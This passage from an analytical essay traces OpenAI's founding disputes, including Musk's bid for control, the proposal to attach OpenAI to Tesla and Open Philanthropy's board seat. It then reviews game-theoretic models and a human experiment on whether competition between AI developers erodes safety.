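Four days later Microsoft offered new terms without the promotion duties. OpenAI would make a "good faith effort" at its sole discretion, and either side could end the agreement at any time. Musk accepted on the condition that Microsoft not use the deal in active messaging, and said that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool would be worth far more than $50 million. In November, however, the two organisations announced a partnership, with Azure as OpenAI's primary cloud.

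OpenAI got most of what Musk wanted, which suggests that a small developer with a good reputation can bargain with a large company. But OpenAI could not rely on a supplier that was free to leave at any time. By 2017 OpenAI wanted to train a program to play the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, and Altman told Nadella that this would need something like $300 million of computing at list prices, according to PC Gamer. Microsoft's cloud executives worked out the cost and refused. One of them said he welcomed the publicity but would not "take a complete bath" for it. OpenAI rented the computers from Google instead. The original three-year contract would not have covered such a large request either, so Musk's changes did not cause the refusal. OpenAI had quickly come to need more computing than a large company would provide for publicity alone.

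### Why small laboratories could no longer keep up

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He explained that until recently a large cluster had only helped a laboratory run many experiments at once, which he did not consider a great advantage, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. Now a cluster could also help run one big experiment quickly.

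Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of chips work together on a single experiment, so they could run experiments a hundred times bigger than a single machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He thought the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger.

In July he added that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, people struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on it, and if it takes less time, they try a bigger model. The amount of computing a laboratory can do in about ten days therefore limits what it can discover, however clever its staff. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible.

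Many of his forecasts were wrong. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and he thought AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, a fifth of what Amazon alone agreed to invest in OpenAI in February 2026. But he was right about the direction, and his argument damaged the original plan more than Hassabis's objection had, because publishing research cannot make many agents equal if only a few of them can afford to use it.

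Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed included an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He hoped for exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras, which would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". Sixteen months earlier, Brockman had described a world in which many agents of similar ability kept each other in check. The founders may have reasoned that they needed a lead before they could share it, but any company could justify its lead that way.

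### Musk asks for control

Chips on this scale required investors, and by the summer of 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a September call in which Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic" organization with the legal form of a company. The three disagreed about who would run it. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, reported that the one demand Brockman and Sutskever would not give up was an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares and the job of chief executive.

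On 13 September Musk proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three more seats, elected by the ordinary shareholders. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Investors and independent experts would join later, bringing the board to 12, or more likely 16, directors. On a board of 16, the founders would have seven votes. Musk's four would give him 25% "influence", which he called his minimum comfort level.

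The rules Musk suggested did not guarantee that his control would end. With only the first seven seats filled, his four appointees would have been a majority. Adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could have blocked a newcomer. As long as his appointees voted with him, Musk could have kept his majority indefinitely. He may not have intended this, since he said in the same email that if everyone they had asked to join the board was truly against them, they should probably lose.

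Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but saw the problem a week later. In a joint letter, reproduced from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, they told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but they had learned during the negotiations that control was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the job. Musk had told them that their power to leave was their greatest protection, but they disagreed, because once a company was really on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it.

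They went on to say that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could build a different one.

The letter contains the most careful reasoning in the emails. The founders had worried about the people at Google, but here two of them judged an arrangement by what it would let anyone do, regardless of who that was. They also asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the thought of making money in two or three years had kept them from raising the issue of control earlier.

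Musk replied within ten minutes that this was the final straw. He said they could start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool providing free money for a start-up. He had some grounds for suspicion. In November Brockman wrote in his journal that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk. OpenAI says that nobody lied to him, and has published longer excerpts from these notes than Musk's lawyers did. It set up a for-profit arm without him in 2019.

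Musk could reply that whoever provides most of a new company's early money usually controls it at first. But the people negotiating with him had concerns beyond money. Altman later testified that when they discussed who would succeed Musk, Musk said that maybe he should pass control to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The trial did not settle whose account of 2017 was right, because OpenAI won on the statute of limitations, as an interview with its lawyers in The American Lawyer (2026) notes.

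### The proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla

By January 2018 OpenAI, a nonprofit, had a plan that needed billions of dollars. Its leaders had considered selling a cryptocurrency to raise the money, but their safety staff were worried about this and Musk opposed it. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had since hired to work on self-driving at Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

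Karpathy explained his reasoning that night. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, which Google's parent company could easily afford with a profit of around $20 billion. OpenAI was burning cash and did not have the funding to reach that scale. It was also publishing its research, and Google could copy any published advance almost immediately and run it on far more computers. Karpathy argued that a competitor too weak to catch up that kept publishing "might in fact be making things worse".

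For example, Sutskever had reported the previous July, apparently as good news, that DeepMind used one of OpenAI's algorithms to produce its latest results in teaching simulated bodies to run and jump.

Karpathy doubted that OpenAI could simply become a business. Building a product would distract from research and take a long time, and investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell a lot more cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever as "exactly right". He thought that even with Tesla, OpenAI's chance of being a counterweight to Google was small but not zero.

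The criticism of open research is very good, and nobody in the released emails answered it. The remedy is much less convincing. Karpathy worked for Tesla, and Musk would have gained through Tesla much of the control that the others had refused him in September. Brockman and Sutskever had already pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. OpenAI would have repeated DeepMind's bargain with Google, without even the promise of an ethics board. OpenAI's staff also did not want to work at Tesla, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024).

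Karpathy also wrote that he saw nothing else with the potential to reach Google's scale of funding within a decade. OpenAI reached it in less time by taking money from Microsoft and other investors, though his warning about pressure from investors has proved more accurate.

Brockman had answered Musk's gloomy email before Karpathy wrote. He wanted OpenAI to expand greatly while keeping what he called the moral high ground. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he said OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. That April, OpenAI put a version of this in its Charter, promising to assist a rival that was about to succeed.

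Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. The public explanation was a possible conflict with Tesla's AI work, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk tried to merge Tesla and OpenAI, emails reveal*. OpenAI says he told its staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla and that he supported OpenAI looking for billions elsewhere. In December 2018, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant compared with Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its resources changed dramatically.

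### Open Philanthropy buys a seat on the board

In March 2017, while the founders argued over control, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years. In exchange, the foundation's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw OpenAI's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked only about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this larger proposal.

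Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the foundation was paying mainly for influence. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Someone who visited every week and sat on the board could encourage safety research there and learn how the field worked. The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure. It now saw no clear disagreement, and expected different starting assumptions to lead to useful discussions.

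Benjamin Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the real benefit to OpenAI was the public approval of a leading AI safety funder for a company that was trying to advance AI. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement striking. The foundation also had close ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky would have learned a lot about OpenAI through these friendships, but they would also have made it awkward for him to conclude that OpenAI was doing harm.

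The foundation said it would judge the grant partly by whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. According to the emails, Altman told Zilis in September 2017 that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. OpenAI created the for-profit in March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled it.

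Outsiders cannot easily tell whether he helped to shape the safeguards that came with it, such as the limit on investors' profits. But $10 million a year could not give him much leverage over an organisation that expected to need billions. Tallinn had run into the same problem at DeepMind. Sympathetic backers can get a hearing for as long as their money matters, which in AI was a very short time.

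### Musk starts xAI

Five years after leaving OpenAI, Musk founded xAI to compete with it, much as OpenAI had been founded to compete with Google. In February 2023, Altman texted Musk that he was grateful for his help and that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk apologised for being hurtful but said that "the fate of civilization is at stake". OpenAI dates xAI's founding to March 2023.

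The best argument for Musk founding a rival to OpenAI is that he was being consistent. By 2023 OpenAI led the field, kept much of its research private and had taken billions from Microsoft. When Musk sued the next year, his lawyers called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. If it was right to found a rival to Google in 2015 because one company should not control AI, it could be right to found a rival to OpenAI for the same reason.

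xAI did not look much like the organisation he had helped to found, however. He testified in 2026 that the opposite of Google would be "an open-source non-profit", according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He also argued that AI had to be kept away from anyone trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported. He had tied it to his other businesses from the beginning. In May 2023 he told staff at Twitter, which he owned, that xAI should pay for new graphics chips and that Twitter would benefit greatly from its work. SpaceX has since bought xAI. Musk thus ended up with roughly what he had wanted for OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, a laboratory under his control with a richer company behind it.

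When asked why xAI had used OpenAI's models in its training if he thought they were dangerous, he said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. This adds to Karpathy's point, because a leader's work also helps those trying to catch up, even after the leader stops publishing it.

### More rivals and a faster race

OpenAI's founders achieved their narrowest aim, which was to keep Google from being the only company with advanced AI. Google dominated the market in 2015, but it now has several leaders. In August 2026, Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. This competition probably would not have developed so soon without OpenAI, which trained many of the people involved and showed investors that others could challenge Google.

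They did much less to put AI under the control of ordinary people. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it was fulfilling its mission by giving hundreds of millions of people a free and useful tool. That is a real benefit, and more than Google offered the public before ChatGPT. But Brockman's theory depended on agents being able to check each other, and ChatGPT users cannot check OpenAI, which can change or withdraw the product. Power has spread from one company to a few, most of which depend on incumbents for their computers.

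Critics say that founding OpenAI left less time for safety work, because more competitors bring in more money and talent and have a stronger reason to release things early. DeepMind had underestimated larger models, so without OpenAI, Google might have taken much longer to build a system like ChatGPT. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* recounts how OpenAI pushed Google to move faster and how Google's recovery then put pressure on OpenAI to do the same.

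The critics can add that the founders' argument has no stopping point, since anyone who distrusts the current leader can use it to justify another developer. Nobody who relied on it in 2015 is well placed to object. Founding a rival also gave the founders a way to go faster themselves, but no way to slow Google. In February 2018 Zilis urged Musk to find some way to "slow Demis down", which she thought was the one clearly good thing he could do. Musk, who had spent two years and tens of millions of dollars on a competitor, doubted that he could do so in a meaningful way.

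In the founders' defence, groups other than Google might also have built powerful AI. Facebook had a large laboratory, and in July 2017 Musk was already worried about China's plan to lead the world by 2030. Sutskever expected the hardware to improve tenfold each year whatever OpenAI did. If all this is right, OpenAI brought ChatGPT forward by perhaps a few years, and the world would have faced much the same race later even without OpenAI.

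The better defence of OpenAI's founding is that a longer lead for Google would have been valuable only if Google used the time for safety, and Google had refused to give anyone outside the company the power to make sure it did. People who expected Google to stay cautious with billions of dollars at stake have more reason to regret the founding than those who expected it to give in to commercial pressure, as it did in 2023. However, Google gave in because a competitor had appeared, and nobody knows how long it would have stayed cautious without one.

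## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed after 2015 without OpenAI, so researchers have built formal models in which developers choose between speed and safety, each acting in its own interest. These models can show what the fear of a race to the bottom depends on and when another competitor would make things worse, but not how dangerous AI is, which the modeler has to assume.

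### How rivals make each other less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that researchers have often returned to. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

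The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the least capable to the most capable. When µ is large, dropping precautions hardly helps.

Enmity, written e, is how much a team minds another team winning. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Musk wrote in 2016 that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, which suggests his enmity was fairly high.

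In the simplest case the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose they have all chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team replaces a rival's AI with its own equally safe one. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

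s = µ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team is completely safe. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − s. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, so the risk is 80%.

Extra teams make each team worry less about cutting corners, because a team with a one in five chance of winning is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. The gain from a small cut in safety is the same however many rivals there are.

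Halving enmity to 0.5 or doubling µ removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. To improve safety, Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which taking risks gains little.

### When information and extra teams help

The researchers were surprised to find that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the formula gives zero risk if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a weak team realises that it can win only by taking risks, and sometimes both teams are weak. If everyone's capability is public, the risk rises to 42%, because the leader can see how far behind the runner-up is and is only as careful as its lead allows.

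In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When skill matters little and enmity is low, public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. For two teams with µ and e both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

Adding teams can also reduce the risk slightly. If teams know only their own capability, µ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The benefit is small and appears only where the danger was already low, so it is weak support for founding rivals.

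### Racing as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how companies might get out of such a race. They treated racing as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them were careful but each has a reason to be careless. They defined cooperation as each company continuing to invest enough in safety while expecting the others to do the same, which would still let the companies compete in every other way.

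Consider a company with one rival. Call its payoff a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if neither is careful. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, then it does better by being careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Askell and colleagues derived five conditions that each make companies more likely to cooperate: they trust each other more (a higher p), gain more if everyone is careful (a higher a), lose less by being careful alone (a higher b), gain less by being careless alone (a lower c), and suffer more if nobody is careful (a lower d).

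Trust in a rival may not be enough to make a company careful. Suppose the outcome is worth 3 to the company if both are careful, 0 if only the company is, 4 if only the rival is, and 1 if neither is. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, carefulness is worth 3p on average and carelessness 3p + 1, so the company should be careless however much it trusts its rival. Now suppose that a fine takes 2 away from a company that is careless while its rival is careful. Carelessness is then worth p + 1, so trust affects the choice, and the company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be.

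The researchers thought a close race would make the problem worse, and cited the assist clause in OpenAI's Charter as a promise made with this in mind. They were more hopeful about companies that deal with each other for years, because each can reward its rivals' caution and punish their carelessness. Very fast progress would remove this incentive to be careful, because a company far enough ahead need not fear retaliation.

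### A race of safe and unsafe moves

In 2020, The Anh Han and colleagues modeled an AI development race as a series of repeated choices. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues describe the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). In every round, two companies each play SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves a company forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it at a higher speed, s. The companies earn a little from their products each round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize. A company that plays UNSAFE throughout may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

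When the prize is close, it matters far more than earnings along the way. Two SAFE companies share the prize. Two UNSAFE companies also share it and get it s times sooner, but each keeps its share only if it avoids disaster. If s is 1.5, both companies do better playing UNSAFE as long as the risk of disaster is below 33%. Above 33%, they would both do better playing SAFE, but a company that plays UNSAFE against a SAFE rival takes the whole prize. A company unsure what its rival will do should therefore still play UNSAFE until the risk reaches 78%. Regulation to enforce safety is useful when the risk is between 33% and 78%, because at lower risks the extra speed is worth the danger and at higher risks companies would play SAFE without being forced to.

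Even in a model designed to study racing, competition does not always produce too little safety. When the prize is far away, companies care mostly about their products, and where the risk is low they may be more cautious than would be best.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied who competed with whom. Their simulated companies chose UNSAFE much less often when a few companies had many connections and most had few. Arranging companies in a regular grid, where each had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. The researchers suggested that regulators might influence a whole industry through a few well-connected companies. The large cloud companies have many such connections, but real companies can also own or supply one another, which the simulated companies could not.

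### What the models of 2026 change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. As in the older model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. The paper also finds that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A rival's disaster would hurt them anyway, so they might as well try to win. This reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a race that none of them wants. Altman made a similar case for founding OpenAI.

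In this model, the number of companies also determines whether more money makes them safer. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, it may also make development safer when there are few companies, since they can spend on both speed and safety. An incumbent that funds a new developer therefore reduces safety by adding a competitor, but it also gives that competitor more to spend on safety, which helps only if there are few companies.

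*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the length and risk of a race that begins with AI able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. It starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which three companies at full speed finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would choose this speed. The 75% is therefore an assumption, and the comparisons with it are more informative. Two companies would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four or five would take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. If a common rule held all three companies to the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

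The gap is so large because a company in a race will delay only for a large reduction in danger. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risk over the whole period. For the companies jointly, waiting another month is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A company racing two others requires a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and fears losing the commercial prize.

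Models disagree about whether one company's restraint would spread, which matters for the idea of a race to the top. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, the others should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what every surviving company keeps, and speed up if it is smaller. Even when rivals slow down, they only partly match the slowdown, so one careful company achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

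Extra safety work has a similar weakness in Gan's model, because companies would use some of the added safety to go faster. If every company raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to do little to slow them.

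Gan's model supports the openness that OpenAI's founders favored. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed of the common rule. Unlike Brockman's argument for openness, this result doesn't depend on anyone restraining anyone else, but it does require publication to be complete and immediate. A company that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would read the published research.

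Restraint is difficult without a rule in all these models, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that two companies interested only in profit can sometimes restrain themselves without one. Each company can change its speed to any value between 0 and 1 at any time, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

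The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it would be to race from the point where AI and safety are level. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain a slowdown, because both earn more by racing. Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Between these boundaries, the companies may both race or both slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring this about alone.

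More danger can thus produce more restraint, as long as the companies know about the danger and share it. Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the older conclusion about information. If companies keep new models secret for a time before release, a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes restraint impossible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so a team can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety it needs to cut. When companies can respond to each other over time, they can also use that knowledge to hold a rival to a slowdown.

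### An experiment with people

Unlike the companies in a model, real people do not calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people recruited online to play a version of the SAFE and UNSAFE game. They paired the participants and told them they represented two companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, a Safe move advanced a company 1 step and an Unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

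The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

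Suppose that companies A and B are in the 60% group and their game ends after five rounds.

| Moves | Steps (A, B) | A's risk of a setback | A's expected points | B's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 5, 5 | 0% | 55 | 55 |
| A Unsafe once, all other moves Safe | 5.5, 5 | 12% | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| A always Unsafe, B always Safe | 7.5, 5 | 60% | 44.8 | 3 |
| Both always Unsafe | 7.5, 7.5 | 60% | 24 | 24 |

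In the second row, A earns 2.4 points for its Unsafe move, 4 for its Safe moves and 100 for winning, and has an 88% chance of keeping the total of 106.4. A single Unsafe move is enough to win and adds little risk, whereas playing Unsafe every time leaves A worse off than if both had played Safe. If B also plays Unsafe once, they tie and each can expect about 49 points. This is much better for B than playing Safe throughout while A plays Unsafe once, but it is worse for both than the 55 points each would get if neither played Unsafe.

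Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The researchers added the 10% group after people behaved differently from what their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

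The worked game suggests one reason raising the maximum from 60% to 90% had so little effect. With a 90% maximum, a single Unsafe move carries only an 18% risk and is still worth about 87 points against a player who stays Safe. The 10% group's behaviour is also easy to defend, because with so little risk, two players who are always Unsafe can expect to earn slightly more than two who are always Safe.

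The study's main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. A rival's Unsafe move in the previous round predicted an Unsafe move in reply, with a coefficient of 0.64 or 0.61 in the two fullest versions. For a player who had just played Safe, a coefficient of about 0.6 means that the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe as they were if the rival had played Safe. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

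This result is tentative because the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the regressions do not isolate cause and effect. In the type of regression they had registered, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than a response to the last move.

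The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Among players who had just seen two Safe moves, those further behind were more likely to play Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions, and only barely. The relationship was slightly reversed in the simpler regressions, and it also seemed to reverse for players who had just played Unsafe. The claim is a reasonable guess about what happened, but the experiment does not establish it.

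The experiment also does not show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Comparing them with people who played alone or for a smaller prize would have been a better test. The setbacks also hurt only the player who suffered them, unlike the shared disasters people fear from AI. The results modestly support the idea that developers respond to each other. If they do, caution might spread as well as carelessness, since players were less likely to play Unsafe after a rival played Safe.

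AI systems are a poor substitute for human players for enlarging the sample. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did.

### When competition rewards safety

Most of these models treat safety as something that only slows a company down, but in most industries customers pay for it. Askell and colleagues explain that people who know how safe a product is will pay less for an unsafe one or refuse to buy it. A company that sells unsafe products also damages its reputation, may have to compensate people it harms, and invites stricter regulation. They point out that drug companies also gain a lot from being early, and suggest that these companies do not race to the bottom because customers, courts and regulators have made carelessness expensive.

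Competition strengthens some of the market pressures on companies to develop AI responsibly. Customers can more easily leave an unsafe company if they have alternatives. Askell and colleagues note that a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market reasons to develop AI responsibly, though it would still have some. They also question how much companies gain by being first. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that they often do better. A smaller advantage from being first would give companies less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

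Cimpeanu and colleagues include customers in the SAFE and UNSAFE game. An unsafe company has some chance of being found out, in which case nobody adopts its product that round and a SAFE rival gets the whole market. The experiment used the same earnings per round, but with no chance of being found out. If that chance were above 58%, a company would earn more in each round by playing SAFE, whatever its rival did. A large enough final prize could still tempt it to play UNSAFE, but the risk of losing customers would encourage it to play SAFE.

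Customers can only do this if they can tell which products are unsafe. A business soon notices if an AI system invents figures or leaks its data, and can change supplier, but it cannot easily tell whether a system has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone cause an epidemic. Even the developer may not know, and if it is overconfident it will spend too little on finding out. Many of the victims would not be the company's customers, and the damage could be far greater than the company could pay for. Competition is therefore likely to improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, but much less likely to prevent a rare catastrophe unless law or regulation makes developers bear more of its expected cost beforehand.

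The models also leave out the main argument for having a careful developer at the frontier, which is that it can discover better safety methods that others can copy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do. Gan gives every company the same fixed share of compute for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two identical players racing to AGI and does not let them choose how much to spend on learning about safety. A careful company in these models can only slow down. It cannot make anyone else's AI safer, so the models do not test the race to the top in the form its supporters usually defend.

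### What a leader does with its lead

Collaboration is supposed to make AI safer by giving one project a comfortable lead, as Hassabis hoped. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone's capability is public, the leader uses its whole lead for safety until it is completely safe. In Gan's model, a leader with no rivals would slow down a great deal, because it would bear all the danger and have nobody to beat.

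The leaders in these models know exactly how dangerous their AI is. A real company might think its systems were already safe, or use its lead to get further ahead. Even Fudenberg and Koh's well-informed leader keeps racing if AI has already gone far beyond what safety research can handle, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A lead is most useful for safety if the company has it early and wants to use it for that purpose.

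The models also count any AI that works as intended as a success, even if its owner uses it to take power. Enmity between teams comes closest to representing the fear of that outcome, but it matters in them only because it leads teams to skimp on safety. Brockman and Sutskever's worry about an "AGI dictatorship" would therefore make a team in the models more hostile to its rivals and increase the risk of an accident, but the dictatorship itself would not count as a bad outcome.

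This omission favours mergers. In the first worked example, going from five teams to two raised the chance of a successful AI from 20% to 50%. Assume that five teams would check each other so well that none could abuse a successful AI. If abuse would be as bad as an accident, the merger would still be worthwhile unless the winner of the two-team race had more than a 60% chance of abusing its power. In the example where five teams were slightly safer than two, merging would not reduce accidents, so any added danger of abuse would be a further reason against it.

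## OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

When Musk left in 2018, OpenAI still needed billions of dollars for computers, but donors had given it about $135 million. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI (2019) said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, so it had decided to grow much faster than planned. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), who reported the remark, compared OpenAI with United Way, a charity that says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

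Altman was probably right that donations would not have been enough to keep OpenAI at the frontier. But he assumed that OpenAI had to be at the frontier. A nonprofit that studied other companies' models, or advised governments about them, would have needed far less money. OpenAI had ruled this out by describing its mission as "primarily" attempting to build safe AGI itself.

### A limit on investors' profits

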